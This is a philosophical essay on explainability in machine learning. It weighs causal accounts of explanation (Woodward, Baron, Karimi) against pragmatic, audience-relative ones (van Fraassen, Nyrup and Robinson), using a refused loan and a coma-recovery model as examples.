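# Explainability in machine learning: causal structure or context of use

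## What is being explained, and where causes could come in

Explainability in machine learning is the extent to which someone can get an explanation of a model, a system built around a model, or one of its outputs. The usual example is a refused loan. In Baron's (2023) version, from *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Sara gives a bank details of her income, age, assets, address, marital status and debts. The bank feeds them into a model, the result disqualifies her, and she asks why.

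Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what an answer to Sara has to contain. On the causal account, it must convey true information about causes. On the pragmatic account, a system is explainable only relative to an audience and a purpose, so what Sara needs depends on who she is, what she wants the answer for and what follows from a mistake.

Her "why" covers more than one question. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) splits it into "why did the bank reject me?" and "what can I do to get the loan in future?" The second question is about recourse, which is what the applicant could do to get a better decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three aims for explanations: understanding the decision, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what to change.

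### The model

A trained model is a function fitted to data. The bank starts from records of past borrowers, each with a list of features (input variables such as income) and a label recording whether the borrower repaid. It picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is a search for the weights w that minimise

ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i) + ρ(w)

over those records. Here x_i is the list of features for borrower i, y_i is the label, ℓ measures the mismatch between the function's output and the label, and ρ is a penalty on the weights themselves, typically there to discourage needlessly complicated fits. Once training ends the weights stay put, and what remains is an ordinary function f, with features going in and a score coming out.

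This procedure does not depend on why some borrowers repaid and others defaulted. If people with many open accounts defaulted more often, the fitted function can use the number of accounts, whether or not having accounts harms anyone's finances. Pearl (2018) reports in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that another researcher calls this kind of learning "function-fitting".

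Baron calls a model opaque when no one understands why it returns the outputs it does. A bank can own every weight in its model and still not understand the outputs. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, a function built from layers of simple connected units, to predict law students' first-year grades from three features. Even that network had 941 weights. The weights completely describe the function, but hardly anyone could tell from them why the network predicted a lower grade for one student than for another. A formula with only a few terms may not be opaque at all.

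### Three kinds of answer

An explanation can be global, covering a model's behaviour as a whole, or local, covering one output. Sara wants a local one, and researchers mostly offer people in her position a feature attribution, a surrogate model or a counterfactual explanation.

A feature attribution scores how much each input feature contributed to the output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, note that asking how much a feature contributed makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead. A common choice is the average over some population, and the scores then divide up the gap between Sara's output and the average output. In a linear model, the score for savings can simply be the weight on savings multiplied by the difference between Sara's savings and the mean.

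For other models, a popular method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to split a joint gain among players. The method reveals Sara's features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over every possible order. It needs stand-in values for the features not yet revealed. One can either infer these from the features already revealed (low savings suggest a low income) or draw them from the population regardless of those features.

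The choice of stand-ins changes which features get credit. Janzing and colleagues take a function of two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂, and suppose that the two features always have the same value in the data. x₂ gets half the credit when stand-ins are inferred from the known feature, because learning x₂ reveals x₁, but none when they are drawn regardless of it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. They fitted a linear model that predicted death within five years without using body mass index. Body mass index still got credit under the inferring method, because it correlates with features that the model did use.

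A surrogate model is a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, often only in the neighbourhood of a single case. According to *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021), the well-known method LIME generates artificial applicants by altering Sara's features, runs them through the bank's model, and fits a weighted regression to the results. The regression equation is the explanation. It may be accurate for applicants like Sara but badly wrong for everyone else, so its designer has to trade off accuracy, simplicity and the size of the region it covers. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model does.

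A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. Wachter and colleagues supply a template: the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had had other specified values, with all other variables held constant, it would have returned score p′. Sara, for example, might be told that the result was a refusal because of her level of savings, and that it would have been an approval if her savings had been at a specified higher level and the rest of her form had been the same.

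To find such a statement, one reverses the procedure of training, holding the weights fixed and searching for the input closest to Sara's that changes the result. Which input is closest depends on how distance is measured, and Wachter and colleagues prefer a measure that tends to favor inputs differing in only a few features. There are usually several candidates, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people a varied set. For their law-school network, the statements for white students mentioned only the entrance exam score, while those for Black students also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network depended on race.

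Wachter and colleagues write that their approach "does not rely on knowledge of the causal structure of the world". The phrase "of the world" matters because the world is only one place where causes could come in.

### Three senses of "causal"

Baron is interested in what caused a model to produce a particular output. He distinguishes this from the causal structure of the world outside the model, such as how income and neighbourhood affect each other in a real society, and from what an individual can control. A "causal" explanation of Sara's refusal could therefore be about any of these three things.

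Causal processes in the world produce the data in the bank's records. For example, losing a job leads to missed payments, and a higher salary leads to higher savings.

A model's output also has causes within the model, namely the inputs that would change the output if someone changed them. Janzing and colleagues distinguish these from causes in the world by separating a person's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. The two normally match, but a clerk could type in something else, and the output would then depend on what the clerk typed. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the true features are related. The causal direction can even be the reverse of the one in the world. An illness causes a patient's symptoms, but in a diagnostic model the recorded symptoms cause the output "ill".

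Finally, an explanation can cover what the person can bring about. This also concerns causes in the world, but only those that start from options Sara has.

Suppose that the bank's model uses savings, age and the number of open accounts, and that the bank never asks about job security.

| | Causes missed repayments? | Causes the model's output? | Can Sara change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure job | Yes | No | Perhaps, with time |
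| Low savings | Yes | Yes | Yes, slowly |
| Many open accounts | No; people already in trouble open more | Yes | Yes, quickly |
| Age | No | Yes | No |

An explanation of the model's output would include savings, accounts and age, while an explanation of why people like Sara miss payments would include their jobs and savings. Sara may also want to know what to do. Closing accounts would improve her score without making her more likely to repay. A secure job would make her more likely to repay, but it wouldn't improve her score until her savings grew.

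An explanation tool can serve one of these interests and fail another. Chen and colleagues tested the two kinds of Shapley value on two tasks. In the first, they built a model of loan default and reset each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values. The model's estimate of the risk fell much further when the ranking came from stand-ins drawn regardless of the known features. In the second, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The ranking with inferred stand-ins recovered more of the 40. Chen and colleagues describe the loan attributions as true to the model and the gene attributions as true to the data. Attributions that are true to the data in this sense still follow correlations, and Chen and colleagues could check the gene ranking against real causes only because they had chosen those causes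 themselves.

### Structural causal models and interventions

The standard way to make talk of causes exact is a structural causal model. This is a set of variables with equations saying how each depends on its direct causes, plus a probability distribution over outside influences. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) writes the equation for a variable V_j as

V_j = f_j(PA_j, U_j)

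where PA_j stands for the direct causes of V_j inside the model (its "parents") and U_j for whatever influences it from outside. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, set up the loan case this way. Outside influences fix salary, salary and further outside influences fix the bank balance, and the bank's model takes both as inputs.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, so that it no longer depends on its usual causes. Formally, this means replacing the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaving every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. With the knob on high, the meat comes out well done. If the flame is then forced to low by some other means, the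 meat comes out rare but the knob stays on high, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes.

The philosopher James Woodward adds the condition, which White and d'Avila Garcez spell out, that an ideal intervention on one variable may affect another only through the first. For example, a pay rise that came with a move to a cheaper town would not be a good test of how salary affects savings, because the move could also affect savings.

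In Sara's case, a gift from a relative is an intervention on her savings and leaves her salary unchanged. A pay rise is an intervention on her salary, and her savings grow too because the equation for savings still holds. The counterfactual template instead changes the salary entry on her form and keeps the savings entry constant. This is also an intervention in the formal sense, but it changes the form rather than Sara's life. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) draws the same contrast between features as independently adjustable inputs to a fixed classifier and features as variables that affect one another.

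### Three levels of question

Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to develop this framework, sorts questions about causes into three levels.

Association concerns what one can expect after observing something. It is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x. At this level, a lender might ask how often applicants default when their savings are as low as Sara's.

Intervention concerns what happens if one does something, written P(y | do(x)). If Sara raises her savings, will the bank approve her next application?

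Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen. P(y_x | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, when in fact X was x′ and the outcome was y′. For example, Sara had a low salary and the bank refused her. A counterfactual question is whether the bank would have approved her if she had taken the better-paid job last year.

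Interventional and counterfactual questions can sound alike. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* distinguishes them by time, since interventional questions typically concern the future and counterfactual ones concern an event that has already occurred.

Pearl's central claim is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Sales records alone cannot show what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because customers would respond to the change. Likewise, records that people with savings repay their loans do not show whether Sara would repay if someone gave her savings. Experiments can answer questions about interventions but not about individual counterfactuals, because nobody can rerun the past to see what would have happened to patients who took a drug if they had not taken it.

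Structural equations fill that gap if they are correct and complete enough. Karimi and colleagues first use the equations to work back from Sara's actual salary and balance to the outside influences that must have produced them. For example, she may save unusually little for her salary. They then replace the equation for salary with the new value and run the remaining equations forward with the same outside influences. This gives the balance Sara would have with the higher salary and her actual saving habits. The method requires that no hidden factor affects several of the variables at once, and that the outside influences can be recovered from the equations.

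Questions about the bank's model alone are far easier to answer than questions about Sara's life, which need equations that the bank may not have. The model is a fixed function whose inputs are all known, so anyone with access can change an entry and run the model again. That one run shows both what the output would be if the entry were changed and what it would have been if the entry had been different.

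The vocabulary hides this difference. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that a "counterfactual explanation" is quite distinct from a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, attribute part of the difference to what the researcher is looking for. In causal inference, the researcher picks the "if", such as a new treatment, and estimates the "then", whereas in a counterfactual explanation the researcher picks the "then", such as an approved loan, and searches for an "if" that produces it. In the second case, the "if" and "then" are linked by correlations that the model learned from its training data, which need not match the processes that produced the data. "Had your savings been higher, the model would have approved you" can therefore be true of the model,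 whether or not saving more makes anyone more likely to repay.

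## The case that explanation requires causal structure

The demand that explanations cite causes is older than machine learning and grew out of problems with a theory that did not require them to. In the 1940s, the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from true premises, including at least one law of nature that the deduction needs. For example, one can explain the position of Mars on some date by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and an earlier position and velocity. Hempel thought that such a derivation lets us understand why an event happened by showing that it was to be expected.

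Wesley Salmon replied in 1971 with the example of a man who takes birth control pills, which now appears in surveys such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. No man who regularly takes the pills gets pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he won't get pregnant. The premises are true, the deduction is valid and the generalisation has no exceptions, but the pills aren't the reason he won't get pregnant. Salmon commented that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations".

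Hempel's theory also has trouble accounting for the direction of explanation. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and can just as well deduce the height from the shadow and the angle. Only the first deduction explains anything, because the pole causes the shadow, not the other way around.

Salmon first tried to solve this problem with probabilities. Among men, the chance of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are statistically irrelevant and have no place in the explanation. That handles the John Jones case, but we can't in general identify causes from probabilities. If A causes B and B causes C, the three show the same pattern of statistical dependence as they would if B caused both A and C. A bank's model learns from patterns of this sort.

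### Woodward's what-if questions

James Woodward's interventionist theory starts instead from what would happen if someone changed things. X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or at least its probability. To explain why Y has the value y, one then needs a generalisation G that relates changes in X to changes in Y, together with the fact that X had the value x. These must be at least approximately true, and G has to be right about the actual case and at least one alternative that an intervention could bring about:

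G(x) = y and G(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

Woodward calls the questions such an explanation answers "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The pills don't explain why John Jones isn't pregnant, because he wouldn't get pregnant if he stopped taking them.

G need not be a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it. The rule fails once the spring breaks, but it explains the force within its range. In machine learning, a surrogate model that is accurate only for applicants like Sara can be a causal generalisation in the same sense.

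In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) argues that all methods for explaining models aim to identify causes in Woodward's sense, whether or not their designers talk about causation. Watson imagines a patient, Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease. Jack has no symptoms and the treatment is dangerous, but the company that licenses the software tells his doctor only that the model is very accurate. If the doctor runs Jack's record again with a lower heart rate and the model no longer diagnoses the disease, then heart rate was causally responsible for the diagnosis, and Jack has at least one proper answer to why he received it. On Watson's view, feature attributions, rule lists and counterfactual explanations succeed only if they meet Woodward's conditions.

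### Baron's argument

Baron turns the philosophers' view into an argument about explainable AI, the field that develops these methods. It has two premises:

1. A person understands why something happened only if the person believes, truly, that some particular factor caused it.
2. Explainable AI aims to give people an understanding of why a model produced its output.

It follows that explainable AI has to put people in a position to form true beliefs about what caused the output.

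Few people would dispute premise 2, which restates one of the aims that Wachter and colleagues set for explanations. The argument depends mainly on premise 1. Baron reports that philosophers generally accept it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is currently controversial whether explanations must cite causes, and one of Baron's own examples challenges the premise. A diamond would not be hard if its molecules were not in a tight lattice. Baron uses this to show that a true counterfactual need not report a cause, since the lattice constitutes the hardness and doesn't cause it. Yet someone who learns about the lattice seems to understand why the diamond is hard. Woodward's theory doesn't settle whether explanations must cite causes, because an interventionist can accept non-causal explanations as well as causal ones.

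The premise is more plausible for Sara's question. She is asking about an event: the model returned a refusal that depended on the numbers on her form, and other numbers would have changed the result. It would be odd to say she understood the refusal if she had no idea which numbers mattered.

Baron argues that satisfying Sara is not always enough, because feeling that one understands differs from understanding. An explanation can produce the feeling because it is familiar or offers a clear plan of action. Genuine understanding requires true beliefs about causes and the ability to draw correct inferences from them, including inferences about similar cases. Suppose the bank blames Sara's savings for the refusal when the cause was her suburb. She may be satisfied, but she will wrongly expect the bank to refuse a friend who has the same savings and lives elsewhere. Baron claims only that genuine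 understanding is at least sometimes the goal of explainable AI, which is hard to deny.

### How many of the causes a counterfactual explanation gives

Baron then uses Woodward's theory to check the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. In that theory, an input is a direct cause of the output if some possible change to it would change the output while the other inputs stay fixed. Suppose Sara would have got the loan if her income had been 4,000 higher, or if her savings had been 4,000 higher. Either change alone would have changed the result, so each counterfactual correctly identifies a cause.

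Often no single change to an input flips the result, and sometimes twenty or more inputs have to change together. Baron treats the whole group as one variable. If a higher income flips the result only in combination with being married, then the pair is a cause, and income and marital status are each part of a cause. Baron therefore concludes that counterfactual explanations always contain some information about causes.

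Baron's definition is slightly too broad, though. It counts a feature as part of a cause when the feature is not a cause on its own but is one in conjunction with other features. If a model never uses the applicant's address, but changing address and income together flips the result, then address qualifies as part of a cause, even though it is as irrelevant as John Jones's pills. The definition also needs to require that the combination would not have flipped the result without the feature. Counterfactual explanations mostly avoid this problem because they look for the closest alternative, and changing an entry that has no effect only makes the alternative more distant.

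Counterfactual explanations can omit causes because the search returns only the smallest change that flips the result. Sara owes 200,000, and with her income unchanged, the model might have approved her only if she owed nothing. If a small change in income would also have flipped the result, the search returns income and leaves out debt. Debt would still be a cause by Woodward's test, which doesn't require the change to be small.

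Omissions matter most to someone who wants to contest a decision. Baron imagines an applicant, Alex, who suspects that the bank's model refused him because of his race. The bank could hide this by defining distance so that a change of race always counts as further away than a change in income, savings or debt. Race would then never appear in an explanation, however much the output depended on it. An honest bank can get the same result by following the common advice to suggest only changes that people can make, which excludes race.

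Baron's remedy is to give people two lists. The first is guaranteed to include every cause and part of a cause, and the second contains counterfactuals chosen for their practical use. The first list would be long, so Baron suggests a searchable database. Baron acknowledges that it is an open question whether anyone could compute the full list. Twenty features form more than a million groups, and each group can take many combinations of values.

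### The rule behind the counterfactual

Baron holds that one true counterfactual about the model can give partial causal understanding. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, and White and d'Avila Garcez require more, because Woodward's definition of an explanation also includes the generalisation G.

Buijsman's example is a baseball that breaks a window. Someone who hears that a slower ball would have left the window intact learns something, but only by filling in the rule that glass breaks when hit above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been heavy enough, because the ball would have fallen to the ground before reaching it. A listener who doesn't work out the role of gravity learns almost nothing from hearing this.

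Someone given a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision can also easily infer the wrong rule. White and d'Avila Garcez describe an applicant whom a bank refuses at an income of $32,000 and would have accepted at $35,000. His income might make no difference to the model until it reaches exactly $35,000, or $34,000 might be enough if he also enrolled on an MBA. He can't learn from the counterfactual which is true, or how much income matters compared with everything else. White and d'Avila Garcez remark that no physicist would accept a few such statements in place of the governing equation.

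They therefore want an equation alongside the counterfactuals. Their method, CLEAR, fits a regression equation to the model's behaviour around a single person and compares the equation's output with the model's. In one example, changing a person's marital status to married moved the model's output to 0.57, whereas the equation gave 0.61. CLEAR reports the gap of 0.04 so that the reader can see how far to trust the equation.

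There is some evidence that people need the rule. Buijsman cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, who explained a system's advice on insulin doses. Participants who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision did no better than those who got no explanation, either at identifying the factor behind the advice or at predicting what the system would do. Those who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but no better at predicting. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against examples alone than for rules, although van der Waa and colleagues suspected that their rules were too narrow, since each applied to only one decision. Buijsman also cites Chromik and colleagues, who found that people generalise from collections of Shapley explanations anyway, but typically get it wrong.

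Asking for a generalisation creates a new difficulty, because the most accurate generalisation about the bank's model is the model itself. It gives Sara's actual result and the right result for every alternative, so it fully meets Woodward's conditions, yet nobody understands it.

Buijsman responds that good generalisations use more abstract variables. If a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, the redness of a scarlet card explains the peck better than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would also peck at other shades of red. One image classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. If it made the mistake because most of the picture was yellow, saying so is more useful than listing pixel values. Variables can also be too abstract. Saying that the pigeon pecked in response to "something stimulating",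 a category that covers red things, food and a tickle on the chin, explains less than saying that it saw something red.

White and d'Avila Garcez run into the same difficulty when they consider who will read their equations. A data scientist may want the equation that best matches the model, with all its interaction terms, while a bank customer might need only a bar chart of the most important features and a few counterfactuals. Woodward's minimal conditions don't determine which to give, and White and d'Avila Garcez let the choice depend on the user.

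### Karimi's theorems

Karimi (2026) gives the most ambitious version of the causal account in *Position*. Karimi thinks the causal model of the system being explained is the ground truth against which to check explanations. Many researchers blame the disorder in explainable AI on the lack of such a ground truth, but Karimi thinks researchers have hardly looked for it.

Karimi sorts what people ask into six questions and matches them to Pearl's levels.

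| | Question | Subject | Pearl's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | What explains the distribution of the data? | Data | Association |
| Q2 | What underlying factors generate the data? | Data | Association |
| Q3 | How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | Model | Intervention |
| Q4 | How do the model's internal mechanisms work? | Model | Intervention |
| Q5 | Why did the model make this decision for this input? | Decision | Counterfactual |
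| Q6 | Why would the decision have differed for another input? | Decision | Counterfactual |

By Karimi's definition, an answer is "accurate and complete" if it coincides exactly with the answer that the true structural causal model gives.

According to the sufficiency theorem, anyone who has the true model can answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided there are no causal cycles or hidden common causes. The proof works up through Pearl's levels. The equations and the distribution of outside influences together determine how the data are distributed, which answers Q1 and Q2. Following the equations from inputs through intermediate steps to outputs answers Q3 and Q4. Answering Q5 and Q6 requires the same procedure Karimi and colleagues used to work out what an applicant's balance would be with a higher salary.

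According to the necessity theorem, a model that differs from the true one in any equation, or in the distribution of outside influences, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. Karimi argues by contradiction, supposing that some such model answers all six correctly. It might match the data but have an arrow backwards, in which case it will be wrong about some intervention. Or it might be right about interventions but wrong about what would have happened in a particular case. Both cases contradict the supposition.

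### What the necessity theorem leaves open

The argument works only if a mismatch is guaranteed, and Karimi assumes that it is. Under Assumption 4.3, any two different causal models in the class under consideration have different answers to at least one of the six questions. The theorem then follows almost immediately. Since the rival differs from the true model, at least one of its answers must differ too, and that answer is wrong by the definition of accuracy.

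Karimi defends the assumption for models that fit the same data but disagree about the direction of an arrow, since an intervention can tell those apart. Other pairs are harder. Suppose that one model has a person's savings depend on salary and thrift (T), where thrift stands for all the outside influences on savings. Another uses extravagance (E), which is thrift with the sign reversed:

savings = 0.2 × salary + T

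savings = 0.2 × salary − E

The two models have different equations, but they make the same predictions about the data, the effects of every intervention and what Sara would have saved on a higher salary. They give different answers only if Q2, the question about underlying factors, is a request for the equations and outside influences themselves. Karimi comes close to treating it that way in the proof. But then one of the six questions is already a request for the causal model, so it is no surprise that only the true causal model answers it.

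The theorem is also about the six questions taken together. A wrong model must fail on at least one of them, but that need not be the one somebody asked. Two economists might disagree about whether low incomes lead people to live in poor suburbs or living in poor suburbs lowers their incomes. At most one of them has the true model of the world, but both can run the bank's model and correctly tell Sara whether it would have approved her form with a higher savings figure.

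Karimi's proof blurs the difference between the bank's model and the world. Karimi assigns Q1 and Q2 to the causal model of the world and Q3 and Q4 to the causal model of the trained system. Yet in arguing that Q3 needs causal knowledge, Karimi warns that a hidden factor might affect both input and output, or that the output might cause the input. Either possibility could mislead someone who has only records to work from, but not someone who can run the model. If the causal model that Sara needs is the trained model written out as equations, then the bank already has it.

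Defenders of the causal account disagree about LIME because they want explanations to be faithful to different things. Karimi criticises LIME for altering a person's features independently of each other, which ignores how the features are causally related in the world. This can produce applicants unlike any real ones, on whom the model's behaviour may be arbitrary. White and d'Avila Garcez also alter features independently, because Woodward's test for a direct cause requires it. They want to know what the model responds to, whereas Karimi also wants the explanation to respect the process that produced the data. Watson complains that people in the field all ask for faithful explanations without saying whether they mean faithful to the model or to that process.

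Karimi's standard also demands exactness. A causal model with one slightly wrong equation fails it, even if every practical conclusion Sara could draw from the model is correct. Woodward asks only for approximate truth and for one alternative case that the generalisation gets right, so a person can accept Woodward's theory and still reject Karimi's standard as too high.

Karimi anticipates the objection that the theorems are tautological and replies that they define an ideal. Karimi compares this ideal to the Bayes optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible given the true probabilities. People rarely have access to that classifier, but it defines what they are trying to get closer to. Karimi thinks that existing explanation methods likewise approximate the true causal model, and that admitting this would let researchers measure progress.

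That is a fair reason to have an ideal, but an explanation can fall short of an ideal and still be an explanation. The comparison with classifiers also helps Karimi less than it seems to. One can measure how far a classifier is from the optimal one by counting its extra errors, but Karimi doesn't yet have such a measure for causal models, and lists defining approximate causal explanations among the problems for future research. Which classifier is optimal also depends on how one weighs errors, such as whether missing a disease is much worse than a false alarm. Defining a measure of distance from the true causal model would also require deciding which errors matter.

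The ideal is often out of reach. Karimi notes that even unlimited data may fit several causal graphs equally well, which is a failure of identifiability. Reaching the ideal wouldn't guarantee understanding either. Karimi says a perfect causal model of the pixels in an image would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts that people use. The sufficiency theorem is therefore about having the information for an explanation, and Sara could have all of it and still understand no more than before.

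Karimi's practical conclusions are much milder than the theorems. Karimi treats structural causal models as one framework among several and accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough when the aim is only to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. Causal knowledge matters more when someone intends to act, a point emphasised by Beckers and by Karimi's earlier work on recourse. Karimi writes that the required level of causal grounding "depends on the stakeholder's objective". Anyone who accepts this has to find out what a person will use an explanation for before deciding how much causal structure to put in it.

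## The case that explainability depends on purpose and audience

The pragmatic account starts from the stakeholder's objective, which Karimi brings in at the end to qualify a theory about causes. Much of the pragmatic account goes back to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who argued in 1980 that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the question's wording doesn't determine what would answer it.

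### What a why-question leaves unsaid

"Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why he ate the apple and not a pear, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. Hunger explains why he didn't give it back, but not why he passed over the pears. Van Fraassen therefore treats a why-question as having three parts, which Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, set out as a triple:

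Q = ⟨P_k, X, R⟩

P_k is the topic, the fact that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, which contains the topic and the alternatives the questioner has in mind. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing can be a reason, such as an earlier event, a motive or a function. Someone who answers "because A" claims that the topic is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A bears R to the topic and its contrast class.

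Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation, R, with an example from Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a doctor gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. All four may be right. But van Fraassen points out that one can't just add the answers together, because the planner takes the brakes as given and imagines a clearer view, while the carriage-builder takes the view as given and imagines better brakes.

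Sara's question is ambiguous in the same ways. If she wants to know why the bank refused her and lent to a colleague on the same salary, her salary doesn't explain the difference, even if a higher salary would have got her the loan. If she already knows which entries lowered her score, she may be asking why people with low savings default more often.

Van Fraassen denies that all these answers are fragments of one complete explanation. An omniscient being with no particular interests would have the information to answer any why-question, but no such question would arise for it, so it would have no explanations. On this view, Karimi's ideal of a true causal model from which every question could be answered would only provide material for explanations.

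Van Fraassen also replies to the flagpole problem with a story about a man who built a tower tall enough for its shadow to cover a certain terrace at every sunset. The shadow seems to explain the tower's height, but the man's wish for such a shadow explains it, and that wish came before the tower and helped cause it. The story is good evidence that interests select among causes, but much weaker evidence that an effect can explain its own cause.

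A defender of causal explanation can accept that people's interests help determine which explanation is appropriate. Wayne, in *Scientific explanation and disciplinary goals*, describes Woodward as holding that context determines only which question people ask, and that once they have fully specified the question and its contrast class, only one explanation is correct. For van Fraassen, people who agree on the topic and the contrast class may still want different kinds of reason without being mistaken.

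### Explaining as something people do

People apply the verb "explain" to facts (the cold explains his sore throat), theories (germ theory explains infections) and people (the doctor explains how the vaccine works). Philosophers such as Potochnik and Wilkenfeld treat the last use as basic. Nyrup and Robinson (2022) build on this view in *Explanatory pragmatism*, their account of explainable medical AI. They define an explanation as a communicative act in which an explainer gives an audience information to help them gain some relevant understanding.

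Wilkenfeld's version defines an explanation by its function, as whatever produces the right kind of understanding in the right circumstances, such as when the audience is paying attention. The definition doesn't require explanations to cite laws or causes. A particular explanation has to cite causes only when the audience couldn't otherwise get the understanding it needs.

Nyrup and Robinson hold that understanding requires the ability to draw inferences. Someone may have memorised from a textbook that the hard disk stores programs and that overheating breaks components. But if he can't work out that his computer stopped because the disk broke, or that he should look for sources of heat, he doesn't understand computers. Baron also ties understanding to correct inferences, but adds that they must rest on true beliefs about causes. For Nyrup and Robinson, which inferences matter depends on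 the purpose. In their example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh. When it breaks, he complains that he doesn't understand it, because his purpose is now to repair it.

### Nyrup and Robinson's definition

On this view, a phenomenon is explainable in a given conversational context to the extent that the explainer can give the audience the information required to draw the inferences about it that are needed for the purposes salient in that context.

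| Element | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context (C) | The conversation in which someone claims that P is or isn't explainable | A regulator questions the bank about refused applicants |
| Purpose | What C makes it important for the audience to achieve | Contesting a wrongful refusal |
| Phenomenon (P) | A model, a system or a single prediction | The refusal of Sara's loan |
| Explainer (S) | A person, perhaps with a software tool, or an automatic generator of explanations | A loan officer |
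| Audience (A) | Whoever has to draw the inferences | Sara |
| Inferences | What A must be able to work out about P | Whether the refusal depended on her race or on a typing error |

Under this definition, explainability comes in degrees and is defined only for a particular audience and purpose. The same model can be highly explainable to developers who want to find its faults but barely explainable to Sara, who wants to contest a refusal.

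The purpose comes from the conversation about explainability, and the audience may not share it. Some other accounts start from what users want to know, or from people's roles in relation to a system. Nyrup and Robinson prefer to start from the conversation because people often disagree about what an audience *should* be able to do. For example, a regulator can insist that refused applicants be able to contest decisions even if most of them would never try.

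Nyrup and Robinson turn the definition into four questions to put to anyone who claims that a system is, or isn't, explainable:

1. Who is the audience, and for what purpose does it need an explanation?
2. Which inferences does that purpose require?
3. What information would let this audience draw them competently?
4. Who is supposed to provide it?

They also list five obstacles, including secrecy, limited technical literacy and complexity. The bank may be unwilling to disclose how its model works, or not allowed to. Sara may not know what it means to say that a model was "optimised" for something. Even an expert who has every weight may be unable to understand a large model, because raising one input may raise or lower the score depending on thousands of others.

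The remaining two, semantic mapping and domain knowledge, concern how the model relates to the world. Nyrup and Robinson illustrate them with an imaginary system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images. It uses a very simple rule, that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, people can't connect them with anything they know about traffic, so the rule lacks a semantic mapping. If the pixels show the turn-off onto a main road leading to the junction, people can see why the rule works and can ask whether it will still work when roadworks divert that road. If the pixels show a car park in another part of the city, people know what the pixels represent but lack the domain knowledge to explain what chain of causes links the car park to the junction.

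More information isn't always the remedy. A hospital might do better to choose a simpler model or train its staff.

### A simple model of recovery from coma

In 2018, Song and colleagues published a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. They developed it with patients at a military hospital in Beijing. The model produces a score on a 23-point scale for signs of consciousness and a yes-or-no prediction. On validation data that included patients from a hospital in Guangzhou, it was right about recovery 88% of the time. Eight patients in the validation data regained consciousness after doctors had scored them below 7, the legal threshold for a family to withdraw life support. The model had predicted recovery for seven of them.

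Song and colleagues described their model as having "good interpretability", and by the usual standards it does. It is a linear function of nine features. The clinical features are the cause of the injury, the patient's age and how long the condition has lasted. The others come from brain scans and measure activity in particular areas or the connections between them. Neuroscientists already use these categories, and earlier studies had linked some of the areas to consciousness. White and d'Avila Garcez's method of fitting a regression equation to an opaque model would add nothing, because this model is already an equation.

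Nyrup and Robinson ask what different people could do with the model. A neuroscientist who wants to build on the study has to compare its correlations with earlier findings and work out their implications for theories of consciousness. The model is highly explainable for this purpose because its equation is short and uses familiar terms. Gaps in knowledge of the brain don't make it less explainable here, since the research is meant to fill them. A researcher might even want some features that don't fit existing knowledge, because a model that matched it everywhere would reveal nothing new.

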